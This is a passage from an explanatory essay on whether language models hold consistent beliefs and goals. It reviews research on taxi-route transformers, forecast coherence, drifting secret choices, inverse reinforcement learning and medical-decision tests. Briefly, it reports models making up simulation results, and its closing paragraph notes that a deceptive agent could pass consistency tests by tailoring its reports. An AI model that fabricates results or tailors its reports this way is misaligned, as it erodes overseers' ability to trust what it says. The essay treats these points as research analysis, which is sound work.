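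Finally, they tested the models with detours, replacing some turns with random legal ones. When 1% of turns were replaced, the share of valid routes from the shortest-route model fell from 99% to 69%. The random-walk model still produced valid routes 97% of the time when half the turns were replaced, and 74% of the time when three quarters were.

Language models of the time showed a similar gap. GPT-4 solved every puzzle in a set about where three people were sitting, but scored only 0.21 on compression. When two sets of clues left the same seating plans possible, its answers about which further clues could be true often differed between the two.

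### Inside the taxi model

All these results come from the models' outputs, which are only indirect evidence about their world models. Vafa and colleagues concluded that the underlying world models were incoherent, but impossible turns can also result from losing track of the current location, even with a perfect map.

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas found in *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) that this had largely happened to the random-walk model. They recorded its activations, the numbers that pass through the network as it processes a route. For each intersection, they averaged the activations over many visits and subtracted the overall average to get a pattern characteristic of that intersection. Using these patterns, they could tell where the taxi was with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections. They could also work out from the activations where each legal turn led, and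 were right about 89% of the turns at intersections they had not used to develop the method.

The model might not use the patterns that the researchers could read, so they also edited those patterns. While the taxi was at one intersection, they subtracted that intersection's pattern and added the pattern for another intersection next to the destination. The model then chose the turn that would have reached the destination from the second intersection in 93% of 200 trials, compared with 0% without the edit.

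The impossible streets appeared because the network stores patterns for more than 4,500 intersections in a small part of its activations, where they overlap. When a taxi has made many turns but is still far from its destination, which rarely happened in training, the pattern for its true position weakens and the pattern for another intersection can become stronger. The model may then choose a turn that is legal only at the other intersection. When Beckmann and colleagues repeated the conditions of the map-drawing test, 8.5% of journeys included an illegal move. Strengthening the correct pattern after each move reduced this to 2.7%.

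The compression scores were misleading for a similar reason. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes that led to the same intersection. The model's activations represented the correct intersection for both routes in every pair, including the 94 that failed the test. The model stopped tracking the location correctly later, during the continuation. Strengthening the correct activation pattern raised the compression score from 0.52 to 0.69 and success on a hard version of the detour test from 63% to 72%. These tracking errors therefore explain some of the model's failures, but perhaps not all.

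The random-walk model's outputs were inconsistent, but its map was mostly accurate. The model was sometimes wrong about its location on the map. In the two models trained on shortest routes, the patterns reliably identified only 13% and 17% of intersections. Another method might find a better map in them, but the simplest explanation is that they learned to produce good routes without one. This fits the earlier theorems, which imply that an agent needs an accurate model only of what its goals depend on.

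Later attempts to train more consistent models have changed their activations more than their outputs. In *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) used shortest routes to train a model to predict several turns ahead and to match its own later activations. When two routes led to the same state, the similarity of the model's activations rose from 0.69 to 0.85, out of a maximum of 1. Compression rose only from 0.11 to 0.14, and the share of routes that were valid with 1% detours rose only from 69% to 73%.

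*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) describes a method that trains a network to predict its own next internal state, and reports that the map drawn from the network's routes looks more like Manhattan. Beckmann and colleagues compared this method with ordinary training in two random-walk models of the same size. With the new method, they could recover the results of 95% of turns from the activations, up from 82%, but success with detours rose only from 77.5% to 78.5%.

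### Different laws of gravity for different tasks

A consistent world model should also be useful for new tasks. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested this by giving trained models a little data about a new task and examining how they generalised. They made up many such tasks, in which the right answer depended only on the state of the world. For tasks with yes-or-no answers, they calculated two scores:

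$$R = P(\text{same answer} \mid \text{same state}), \qquad D = P(\text{different answers} \mid \text{different states})$$

If two sequences of moves in the board game Othello lead to the same board, a model that has learned to base its answers on the board should answer any new question about them in the same way. A model that always gives the same answer also does this, so it has a perfect *R*, but its *D* is 0. A good model needs to do well on both.

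In the main experiment, a transformer trained on simulated planetary orbits predicted orbits accurately, even in solar systems it had not seen. After further training on a small number of examples of the gravitational force on a planet, it predicted forces elsewhere that implied a nonsensical law of gravity, and the law changed with the sample of data. In Othello, models tended to treat two boards alike if the boards allowed the same next moves.

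A model that uses a different law of gravity for each set of problems resembles an agent with fragmented beliefs. But the further training changed the network, so the experiment may be better evidence of what the model learns easily than of what it already believed. The Othello result also has a more favourable explanation. Beckmann and colleagues found that intersections with the same legal turns had similar patterns inside the random-walk taxi model, although the model could still tell them apart. This similarity limits the damage when the model gets its location wrong, because a turn that is legal at the wrong intersection is often legal at the right one too.

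### Betting against forecasts

These transformers learned one narrow task each. To test general-purpose language models, Andrews and Sarkar asked 15 of them to forecast stock returns for 100 stock-date pairs. Each model saw the previous 60 daily returns, without the company's name, and gave the probability that the next day's return would fall in a given range. The researchers divided the possible returns into four ranges, which combine into 14 events that are neither impossible nor certain, and asked about each event in a separate session. Including variations on this test, they collected 365,100 forecasts.

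In one case, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a fall of up to one standard deviation, 0.3833 to a rise of less than one standard deviation, and 0.8167 to one or the other. The first two should add up to the third, but their sum is 0.0334 lower. If tickets are priced at these probabilities, a bettor who buys a third of a ticket on each of the first two events and sells a third of a ticket on the third makes a sure profit of 0.011.

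The average sure profit, per unit staked, ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. The sure profit equals the distance to the nearest coherent forecasts, so to make Mistral's answers coherent, we would have to change at least one of its probabilities by about 20 percentage points on average. For GPT-OSS-120B, a change of 0.2 points would be enough.

The models differed much less in accuracy. Their average squared errors ranged from 0.197 to 0.216, while answering 0.5 to every question would score 0.25. But the more coherent models tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91. We should partly expect this from de Finetti's result that incoherent credences can always be made more accurate, although general ability probably improves both coherence and accuracy. Some of the models may have learned the actual returns in training, which would make the accuracy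 scores less reliable but would not excuse any incoherence.

Forecasts of related events were less coherent. This is partly automatic, because adding claims can never lower the sure profit. Andrews and Sarkar therefore compared sets of eight closely related events with sets of eight less closely related ones. With GPT-OSS-120B, the sure profit was higher for the closely related sets, by 0.001 when they involved two stocks and by 0.002 when they involved two days. These differences are small, but the model's average in the basic test was only 0.002.

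Irrelevant remarks had a larger effect, raising the same model's incoherence as much as tenfold. The most harmful was a note in which the user said they knew little about forecasting but had a gut feeling that the probability was around 70%. Remarks about the user's phone battery being at 70% and about having had coffee also made the forecasts less coherent. The gut feeling probably does so much harm because it accompanies every question. If it pulls the probabilities of an event and its negation both towards 70%, they will add up to more than 100%.

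Like the courier, GPT-OSS-120B had steady answers that conflicted with each other. When Andrews and Sarkar asked it the same questions five times, 95% of its answers were identical every time. The incoherence was therefore not mainly due to chance, and averaging the answers reduced it only a little.

Language models can nevertheless forecast well when combined. Andrews and Sarkar cite earlier studies in which ensembles of models rivalled groups of people. Those studies measured combined forecasts, whereas the stock-return test measured one model at a time, so the results do not show whether a good forecaster can be as incoherent as Mistral.

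### Two ways to read a probability

Andrews and Sarkar treated the number a model wrote as its credence. Researchers can also ask a yes-or-no question and look at the probability the network gives to "yes" as its next word. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) compared the two methods on Qwen3.8-27B with its reasoning turned off. They asked it 480 pairs of questions, one about whether a label applied to a text and the other about whether it did not. The probabilities for each pair should add up to 1. On average, the sums were off by 0.29 for the next-word probabilities and 0.12 for the written ones.

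The next-word probabilities for a statement and its negation usually added up to less than 1, and in 196 of the 480 pairs the model favoured "no" for both. The written probabilities added up to slightly more than 1 on average. Jev, a specialised model that returns probabilities instead of text, missed a total of 1 by only 0.06.

Qwen's credence in a statement is therefore hard to determine. Next-word probabilities come directly from the network, but they are also outputs and depend on how the model tends to use the word "no", so they may not reflect its real beliefs. Some of the contradictions that researchers measure may come from how they ask the questions.

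Even so, an unstable answer is a sign that the model may be wrong. In *Is This Your Final Answer?*, Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026) put irrelevant sentences before questions and measured how much the answers changed. For example, they told a model that an artist might release an EP in any year of their career, then asked which EP the singer Rosalía released in 2019. Across 26 models, stable answers were more likely to be correct. A randomly chosen right answer to an arithmetic problem was more stable than a randomly chosen wrong one about 92% of the time. For statistics questions, this figure was only 60%, so models are sometimes consistently wrong.

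### One conversation or several

Language models contradict themselves much less within a single conversation than across separate ones. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, tested three models on 30 scenarios about future events. The scenarios tested three rules: equivalent descriptions of an event should have the same probability, the probabilities of a complete set of exclusive outcomes should add up to 1, and an event cannot be more likely than something it implies. When they asked each question in a new conversation, the models broke almost every rule in more than half of the scenarios that tested it. When they asked all the questions in one conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro broke the rules in 10% of scenarios and Gemma-4-31B in one of the 30.

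Andrews and Sarkar found the same pattern. When they asked GPT-OSS-120B about all 14 events at once, its incoherence almost disappeared.

Filbry and colleagues suggest that models can apply the rules of probability but have no lasting set of beliefs shared across conversations. This seems plausible, although outputs alone cannot prove it. A model that can see its earlier answer of 0.7 only has to subtract it from 1 to give a coherent answer about the negation. It may have had no settled view about the negation beforehand, or a conflicting one.

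A model is more consistent for a user who asks everything in one conversation than for a company that sends it thousands of separate questions. We could describe the model with an access table that has one row for each conversation, but the table would be useful only if conversations fell into a few types with predictable answers, and a remark about coffee can apparently change which row applies.

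### Updating on evidence

Filbry and colleagues also tested whether models change their probabilities correctly when they receive new evidence. By Bayes' rule, the new probability of a hypothesis θ is proportional to its old probability multiplied by the probability of the evidence if θ is true:

$$p_k(\theta) \propto p(y_k \mid \theta, \xi_k)\, p_{k-1}(\theta)$$

Here *y_k* is the result of the *k*-th experiment, *ξ_k*. If two hypotheses each start with a probability of 0.5 and the result is three times as likely under the first, the probability of the first should rise to 0.75.

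In one test, models had to identify an invented protein from eight possibilities by choosing from six experiments. They received the starting probabilities and a full description of how each experiment worked, so the researchers could calculate the correct answer. The other test, a game of twenty questions about animals, had no external standard, so the researchers compared a model's overall probabilities with those implied by its own judgments about individual questions and answers.

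Without step-by-step reasoning, the models did badly at both. They gave the right hypothesis a probability more than 30 percentage points lower than an ideal Bayesian agent did. With reasoning, their answers to the simpler protein problems were almost exactly right, and Gemma-4-31B identified the protein as well as the ideal agent did. In the animal game, Gemma's probabilities stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions.

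Harder protein problems had no exact formula. Models identified the need for a simulation, but without a way to run one, they sometimes made up the results. When the researchers let Gemini 2.5 Pro run code, it wrote a working simulation and produced estimates close to the correct probabilities.

These results suggest that a language model's consistency depends partly on how much it reasons before answering. With enough reasoning, it can form consistent beliefs about the problem at hand, even if its quick answers conflict. Testing a model without reasoning may therefore exaggerate how inconsistent it will be in a long task, while letting it reason may hide conflicts that affect its quick decisions.

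### Keeping a secret choice

The tests described so far concern predictions. In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could stick to a choice. They gave a model ten numbers or ten things and told it to choose one secretly. A second model then tried to identify the choice with yes-or-no questions. After each answer, the researchers copied the conversation and asked the first model there which option it had chosen, so that the question did not appear in the real game.

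| Model | Turns on which its number changed | Turns on which its thing changed | Number games with contradictory answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43% | 23% | 0% |
| Seed-1.6 | 17% | 11% | 43% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 38% | 38% | 81% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 12% | 0% |

The reported number changed at least once in almost every game. GPT-4o never contradicted itself in its answers, even though its reported number changed on 43% of turns. This is possible because several numbers can fit the same answers. If a model has said only that its number is above 50, it can switch from 62 to 87 without contradicting itself. Consistent answers are therefore weak evidence that a model has a fixed target.

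Luo and colleagues measured what they call an internal belief by asking the model, so it is also an output. The conversation contains no record of the secret choice, and the model may never have made one, in which case it had no target that could drift before someone asked. When the researchers put the chosen target in the conversation, it stopped shifting, so the result is weak evidence about goals that a user has written down. The models tested are also old by late-2026 standards.

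Luo and colleagues then trained a smaller model, Qwen-2.5-14B, in two ways. The first penalised the model for changing the probabilities it gave to each possible target. This reduced the changes from 37% of turns to 14%, but the model still contradicted itself in every game. The second trained it on answers from games without contradictions, after which it contradicted itself in only 14% of games but still changed its number on 32% of turns. At least in this model, training can therefore make the target steadier or the answers more consistent without much improving the other.

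### Preferences, moral judgments and assigned goals

Preferences can be tested in much the same way as probabilities. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) asked language models to choose between pairs of outcomes and fitted a utility function to the models' choices. They found that the choices of larger models were more consistent with a single function.

However, Trhlik and colleagues varied the writing task and found that a model can be consistent in one setting but have different preferences in another. At the median shift they measured, a model that would give up ten of one thing to get one of another might give up about 25 in a different setting. Both studies rely on choices, so neither can separate a model's values from its beliefs about what an outcome involves.

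Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) looked for contradictions in the moral judgments of three small language models in *Incoherent by Design?*. They wrote four scenarios, such as lying to a dying mother with dementia about her husband's death, and made versions of each that asked about duties, consequences or virtues. They worded each version three ways and gave every wording to each model. With help from an AI system, they translated the answers into logical formulas, then compared each pair of answers to the same version.

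They report contradiction rates of up to 78%. The highest rate is for questions about duties in the mother's scenario, where seven of nine pairs were contradictory. Across all scenarios, their tables show contradictions in 19 of 108 pairs, or 18%.

Even this figure may be too high, because the wordings were not equivalent. One described the lie as a violation of the duty to tell the truth, and another described telling the truth as a failure to protect a vulnerable person. The question in both was whether "this" was morally correct, so a person with firm moral views could reasonably give different answers. Nokhiz and colleagues also count as contradictory a pair of answers that many people would accept together. In the first, a model said that the right choice depends on motives and consequences, and in the second, that it depends on weighing honesty against harm.

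An assigned goal is easier to test, because we know what the model is supposed to be doing. In the simulated stock market of Menon and colleagues, some of the models that drifted could still identify the correct goal. To tell whether they had stopped aiming at it or were aiming at it badly, we would have to examine the network as well as the outputs.

### A map and a destination in one network

Most of these experiments measured either what a system predicts or what it prefers. Some researchers connect the two by testing whether a model's stated beliefs explain its decisions. Beckmann and colleagues went further with the taxi models, measuring both the map and the pursuit of a destination inside the same network.

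In the random-walk model, the researchers found a pattern that represents the direction from the taxi's position to its destination. When they set the pattern to a direction they chose, the taxi followed that direction over the next 12 moves, with a typical error of 18 degrees. When they removed the pattern, the taxi still made legal turns but became much worse at reaching distant destinations. The model therefore uses its map to keep the taxi on real streets and this pattern to steer it towards its destination.

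The two shortest-route models also had a compass, although their activations contained little sign of an accurate map. Taxis followed it with typical errors of 26 and 23 degrees, compared with about 90 degrees for a random direction. In a smaller random-walk model, the compass likewise developed during training before the model could reliably track its location. A network can evidently steer towards a destination without an accurate map, although this does not show that its map contradicts itself. The goal is also very simple. The user supplies it at the start of each journey, and it lasts only until the journey ends.

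The taxi model does not separate its goal from its beliefs as neatly as the courier did. When Beckmann and colleagues changed only the destination in difficult journeys, the pattern for the taxi's current position weakened in 87% of cases. Changing the goal therefore made the model more likely to lose track of the taxi's position.

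## Whether a system with inconsistent beliefs has goals at all

We know the courier wants fast deliveries because we stipulated it. Nobody stipulated what a language model wants, and its answers often conflict, so it may not want anything. That depends partly on what it takes to have a goal, and philosophers have two main theories about this.

### Goals as explanations of behaviour

Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett developed versions of *interpretationism*. As Lederman and Mahowald (2024) summarise it in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it is rational and has them explains its behaviour well. On this view, what happens inside the system does not matter directly.

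Lederman and Mahowald use this theory to argue that language models may well have beliefs and desires. Models can apparently invent a name for something new and use the name to refer to it. This is hard to explain if a model only passes on what people have written, as a library does, because nobody had used the name for that thing before. It is easier to explain if the model has beliefs and intentions.

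On Stalnaker's theory, beliefs and desires are defined together. Wanting something means being disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if your beliefs were true (quoted in Goldstein and Levinstein 2024, *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*). This definition is hard to apply to a system with contradictory beliefs, because they can't all be true. Stalnaker's idea of dividing beliefs into fragments helps, since we can apply the definition to one consistent fragment at a time.

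*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) quotes a definition that requires the hypothesis to predict the system's actions "sufficiently well", which leaves open how much inconsistency the theory can allow. The philosopher Simon Goldstein describes a range of standards in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*. Under the strictest, a system has beliefs and desires only if its preferences satisfy all the axioms of decision theory. Most people would fail this test, as would the courier. A more lenient standard attributes to a system whatever credences and utilities most naturally fit its choices, even if only approximately.

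Goldstein thinks such attributions can survive two kinds of failure. An organism might maximise expected utility 95% of the time and choose at random otherwise, and no other theory would describe its behaviour better. Or it might maximise expected utility except when a particular bias interferes. The courier resembles the second organism because its contradiction interferes predictably.

Even a much more confused courier could have a recognisable goal. Suppose its planner picked a new credence about the bridge at random each morning. Nobody could predict its route when the road took 20 minutes. But it would always take the bridge if the road took 45 minutes, because the bridge takes 40 at worst, and it would always take the road if the road took 9. We could still predict its behaviour from its goal whenever one route was better whatever it believed about the bridge. We would lose this evidence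 of a goal only if the courier was also confused about the journey times.

### Goals as internal states

According to *representationalism*, which Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske defended, a system believes something only if it has an internal state that represents that thing and has the right effects on the system's other states and actions. Similarly, a goal can be an internal state that represents a target and steers behaviour towards it. The courier's stored instruction is an example, and so is the compass that Beckmann and colleagues found in the taxi models.

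On this theory, contradictory beliefs are a less direct threat to goals. They still matter, because a state counts as a goal only if it guides what the system does. If the courier's software contained the instruction "deliver fast" but no planner used it, fast delivery would not be the courier's goal. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models have internal representations of the world. One of their main examples is a network trained on lists of Othello moves. Researchers could tell from its activations whether each square was black, white or blank, with an error rate of 1.7%. But Goldstein and Levinstein leave open whether language models have goals, and consider instability the most serious objection to the claim that they do. If a small change in wording makes a model behave very differently, it is hard to see the model as pursuing one goal by various means.

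They suggest two replies. Each conversation might involve a different agent, so that an agent playing chess wants to win and an agent writing a poem has no interest in chess. Or the model might have one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and give different answers in different conversations because it does not always say what it believes. The second reply needs more detail before anyone can test it, since almost any answer might please somebody. It also does not obviously explain why a remark about coffee made a model's forecasts less coherent.

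### Why a next-word predictor might contradict itself

Goldstein argues that language models are bound to contradict themselves because of how they produce text. A model gives a probability to each possible next word, then outputs either the likeliest word or one drawn at random according to those probabilities. Suppose *A* and *B* cannot both be true, and we ask about them in separate conversations:

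| Question | Probability of "yes" | Probability of "no" | Likeliest answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is *A* true? | 0.4 | 0.6 | No |
| Is *B* true? | 0.4 | 0.6 | No |
| Is *A* or *B* true? | 0.8 | 0.2 | Yes |

The probabilities are coherent, because 0.4 and 0.4 add up to 0.8. But a model that always gives the most likely answer will answer no to *A*, no to *B* and yes to "*A* or *B*", which is a contradiction. Drawing answers at random is worse, because the model will then sometimes answer yes to *A* and sometimes no.

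This example alone does not show that the model is irrational. If you thought two horses each had a 40% chance of winning a race, you would give the same three answers if you had to say yes or no. Goldstein notes that some philosophers consider such guesses perfectly rational. He therefore imagines asking the model for probabilities instead. Suppose it divides its confidence between three views about the chances of *A* and *B*:

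| View | Model's confidence in the view | Chance of *A* | Chance of *B* | Chance of *A* or *B* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| Second | 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Third | 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |

The most likely answer is 30% when we ask about *A* and 40% when we ask about *B*. But the second and third views both put the chance of "*A* or *B*" at 30%, so that answer has a probability of 0.6 and the model gives it. A bookmaker can sell the model a $30 ticket that pays $100 on *A* and a $40 ticket that pays $100 on *B*, and buy from it a $30 ticket that pays $100 on "*A* or *B*". The payouts cancel, so the model loses $40 whatever happens. A person with the same doubts could avoid this by averaging the three views, which gives coherent answers of 21% for *A*, 25% for *B* and 46% for "*A* or *B*".

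The model's preferences can go wrong in the same way. Suppose it gives a probability of 0.4 to the ranking *A* > *B* > *C* (best to worst), and 0.2 each to *B* > *C* > *A*, *C* > *A* > *B* and *C* > *B* > *A*. It then chooses *A* over *B*, *B* over *C* and *C* over *A*, each with a probability of 0.6. If it pays a little for each swap, someone can use it as a money pump.

#### Two premises about probabilities

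Goldstein's argument depends on two premises. The first is *semantic coherence*, meaning that the model's word probabilities reflect a single set of probabilities for the claims themselves. For example, "yes" must be as likely in reply to "Is *A* true?" as "no" is in reply to "Is *A* not true?" The second is that the model is uncertain which answer to give. If it always gives the most likely answer, its confidence in every view must be below one half. If its confidence in the first view above were 0.6, that view would supply the most likely answer to every question, and the answers would be coherent.

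Goldstein defends both premises by pointing to how models learn. A model that learns to predict human text should spread its probabilities over the things people write. It could avoid the first contradiction by giving "no" a probability of 1 when we ask about "*A* or *B*", to match its answers about *A* and *B*. But this would make it worse at predicting text, because people who accept *A* usually accept "*A* or *B*" too.

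Neither premise is certain to hold for current models. Li, He and Li found that Qwen3.8-27B's next-word probabilities often favoured "no" for both a statement and its negation. This violates semantic coherence but does not make the model more consistent. Developers also train models by rewarding good answers, which Goldstein considers irrelevant. But a reward for accurate forecasts would favour the averages of 21%, 25% and 46% over the most likely single view.

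Models that reason before answering can also calculate such averages in writing. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that once GPT-OSS-20B had reasoned about its next move in a maze, the probability it assigned to the chosen move approached 1. The model may still reason differently on another attempt and choose a different move. Goldstein has therefore identified a source of incoherence, but has not shown that every language model must be exploitable.

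#### From incoherence to goals

Goldstein makes a further claim about whether language models have beliefs and desires. We explain human mistakes as departures from an underlying tendency to pursue goals, but he thinks a language model's outputs are better explained by its word probabilities.

Every output of a language model follows its word probabilities, but that doesn't seem enough to show that the model has no goals. This explanation predicts nothing until we know what the probabilities are. If the easiest way to predict them during a chess game is to assume that the model is trying to win, then attributing that goal to it is useful. Similarly, a chess program's moves follow from its code, but its opponents do better by considering which moves would help it win.

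Goldstein also considers whether a model could have coherent beliefs and desires that its outputs fail to express. He imagines a person trapped inside a language model who can set its word probabilities but cannot change how it turns them into words. The person's family would see only incoherent bets, though the person would still have goals. Goldstein doubts that current models contain anything similar. He argues that human beliefs and desires together determine how attractive each action is, whereas a model's internal states only make some words more likely than others.

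The taxi models are evidence against this contrast. In the random-walk model, the map and the compass together affected which turn was most likely. Goldstein accepts that something like this could happen in principle, but replies that the outputs would still lack the coherence we expect of rational action. That objection matters less to a representationalist, who can count the internal state as a goal if it reliably steers the system.

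### One agent per model or one per conversation

Goldstein's examples involve separate conversations. Within one conversation, a model that has already given *A* a 30% chance and *B* a 40% chance can use those answers to give "*A* or *B*" a 70% chance. He therefore distinguishes the agent of the *model* from the agent of the *context*. Even if the model is too inconsistent to be an agent, each conversation might produce an agent that is consistent until the conversation ends. The tests by Filbry and colleagues fit this idea, since two of the models they tested rarely broke the rules of probability within a conversation.

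Goldstein compares a context agent to a person who prefers *A* to *B*, *B* to *C* and *C* to *A*, but who sticks to earlier choices. After choosing *A* over *B* and *B* over *C*, this person also chooses *A* over *C*, and so never cycles through the options. We could say that the first choices made the person's preferences consistent, or that the preferences are still inconsistent and the person has learned not to act on one of them. We could describe a language model in either way.

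If the agent is the context, its goals may be stable over time but not across contexts. A new conversation uses the same network but lacks the earlier answers, so it may lead to different preferences. If a user starts every conversation with the same instruction, successive agents could pursue the same goal, but the goal would be stable because the user repeated the instruction, not because the model had kept its preferences.

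### Confused beliefs or unusual goals

Interpretationists have to work out a system's beliefs and goals together. With animals, we can usually assume that they want things like food and safety, and infer their beliefs from what they do. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that with language models we are often unsure of both, so many combinations of beliefs and goals fit the same behaviour and there may be no fact about which is correct.

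The courier has the same problem. Suppose an observer sees it take the bridge on some mornings and the 20-minute road on others. It could have one goal and two beliefs, or one belief and two goals. For example, it might always have credence 0.7 that the bridge is open, but minimise its expected time on some mornings and the expected square of its time on others. When it minimises the expected square, the bridge scores 550 and the road scores 400, so it takes the road.

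The observer can rule out this alternative with another experiment. If the road took 24 minutes, a courier with two beliefs would still switch routes, but a courier with two goals would always take the bridge, because 24² is 576. The observer could keep the two-goal explanation by raising the time to the power of 2.4 instead of squaring it. Both explanations would then predict almost the same choices for every road time. But if a closed bridge took only 20 minutes and the road took 14.5, the courier with two beliefs would still switch, while the courier with two goals would always take the bridge.

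#### Wanting the opposite and planning badly

These experiments work only because both explanations assume that the courier plans well given its beliefs and goals. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption. They describe an agent by a reward function *R*, which says what it wants, and a planner *p*, which turns what it wants into a policy π, meaning a rule for what to do in each state:

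$$p(R) = \pi$$

The planner contains all the agent's skills and biases, so contradictory beliefs count as part of the planner. Any reward function can fit any policy if we choose a suitable planner. For example, four explanations fit everything the courier does:

- It wants fast deliveries and plans in the way we have described.
- It wants slow deliveries, but its planner always does the opposite of what would serve its goal.
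- It wants to do exactly what it does at each moment, and does it.
- It wants nothing and follows a fixed rule.

The third is the construction Shah used to show that any behaviour maximises some utility function. More observations cannot distinguish between these explanations, because they predict the same behaviour from the courier in every situation.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation does not help. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces the planner and the reward function. Every explanation must contain enough information to reproduce the agent's behaviour, and the last two contain little else. A sensible explanation of a person has to contain more, such as how much an irrelevant number affects what the person will pay for chocolate and for wine. The second explanation is about as simple as the first because it only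 adds a minus sign to the planner and another to the reward.

The argument has some gaps. The length of a program depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the right explanation is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that sensible explanations of people are more complicated than the alternatives. The conjecture is probably false of the courier, whose goal and two beliefs are a very short description of its behaviour. But even for the courier, the explanation that it wants fast deliveries is barely simpler than the explanation that it wants slow ones.

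The forum post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* compares this problem to choosing between two physical theories that make identical predictions. We could use either theory to make predictions, so the choice has no practical importance. Choosing between accounts of an agent's goals does matter if we want to help the agent, because a dispatcher who thought the courier wanted slow deliveries might close roads to help it. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem about this risk. A helper's regret is how far its results fall short of the best possible ones. If the helper makes no assumptions about what the agent wants, then whatever it does, there is some possible reward function for which its regret is at least half the maximum.

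#### What inverse reinforcement learning assumes

Inverse reinforcement learning is a set of methods for inferring a reward function from behaviour. Most methods assume that the agent chooses the best actions or comes close to doing so. A common version assumes that the agent's mistakes are random and that it makes costly ones less often:

$$P(\text{action}) \propto e^{\text{value of the action}}$$

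This assumption can make a contradictory belief look like a preference. Suppose the bridge is open 70% of the time, so that it takes 19 minutes on average, and the courier takes each route on half its trips. A program that is given this 70% figure, and assumes that the courier knows it too, will infer from the even split that the courier values both routes equally. Since the bridge is a minute faster on average, the program will conclude that the courier dislikes crossing the bridge as much as it dislikes an extra minute of travel. Recording more trips will increase the program's confidence in this conclusion rather than correct it.

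Some methods allow for particular biases, such as short-sightedness, but someone has to specify the biases. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we always need "normative assumptions" about what counts as a reasonable goal or a reasonable way of planning. They think people usually agree about each other's motives because they share such assumptions.

Interpretationists make one of these assumptions, that the system is roughly rational. This rules out the interpretation that the courier wants slow deliveries but always plans badly. It does not rule out the interpretation that the courier wants to do exactly what it does, so interpretationists also need some limit on which goals to consider. Representationalists can look for evidence inside the system, which the theorem does not cover. If the courier's software ranks routes by expected time and picks the fastest, that is good evidence that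 the courier wants fast deliveries.

### Testing whether stated beliefs explain decisions

Even if we don't know a model's goals, we can test whether its stated beliefs could explain its decisions under some goal. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, by Yamin and colleagues, describes such a test. The researchers showed a language model information about a patient and asked for the probability that the patient had a certain condition. In a separate conversation, they gave it the same information and asked it to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer the decision. They then checked whether the answers met two requirements.

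The first is that the stated probability must contain everything the model knows that affects its decision. Suppose a model states a 30% chance of heart disease for patients in two groups but diagnoses it only in the first group, which turns out to have it more often. The model's decisions then reflect information that its stated probability leaves out.

The second is that decisions must follow the stated probability. As the probability of illness rises, the model should shift towards actions that are relatively more valuable when the patient is ill. If *q_a(p)* is how often the model takes action *a* when its stated probability is *p*, and *d_a* is how much more valuable that action is for an ill patient than for a healthy one, then for any *p* less than *p′*,

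$$\sum_a q_a(p)\,d_a \le \sum_a q_a(p')\,d_a$$

The researchers don't need to know the values *d_a*, because they check whether any set of values, other than one that treats all the actions alike, would satisfy this condition. They assume only that an action's value depends on the action and the patient's true condition, not on the information the model saw. Without this assumption, a utility function could reward whatever the model did.

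Yamin and colleagues prove that if a model meets both requirements, it makes the same decisions as some nearly rational agent that really has the stated beliefs. If it fails either one, no agent of the kind they consider could have those beliefs and make those decisions. The result covers a wide range of agents, including those that make random errors or balance expected utility against keeping to a default policy.

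#### Four medical tasks

The researchers tested four models on four tasks, using 200 cases for each task and repeating each case five times. The tasks on structural heart disease and diabetes used real patient data, while those on the causes of fever and of crying in children used probability models built by a pediatrics expert.

All 16 combinations of model and task failed the first requirement. To measure how badly, the researchers predicted each patient's condition from the model's stated probability, then added its decision and recorded how much the squared error fell:

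| Model | Average reduction in error | Tasks where decisions clearly followed stated probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% | 2 of 4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | 3 of 4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% | 2 of 4 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% | 2 of 4 |

For the three stronger models, the stated probabilities therefore left out fairly little on average, but some gaps were large, such as a 22% reduction for DeepSeek-R1 on heart disease. Nine of the 16 combinations clearly met the second requirement, only one clearly violated it (Llama 4 Scout on fever), and the other six were inconclusive. These models are more than a year old, so newer ones may do better.

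Yamin and colleagues also tested whether the models' probabilities were coherent by comparing the overall probability of illness each model gave with the average implied by its answers for different possible values of another fact about the patient. The two often differed widely, and the models that did well on the decision tests did not always do well on this one. Even when a model's stated beliefs contradict each other, they can therefore help predict its decisions.

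The courier example shows why the two kinds of test can disagree. Suppose the courier's messaging software reports a 50% chance every morning that the bridge is open, while its planner sometimes uses a credence of 0.7. If the planner's choice of credence is unrelated to whether the bridge is open, we learn nothing more about the bridge from the courier's route, and the courier meets the first requirement despite its contradictory beliefs. But if the planner tends to use 0.7 on mornings when the bridge is open, the route gives us information that the report left out, and the courier fails that requirement.

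An agent skilled at deception could pass both tests by making its reports fit its decisions, so passing would not prove that a model had the beliefs it stated. A model that fails them may still have beliefs that differ from the ones it states.

### Can anyone measure goal-directedness?

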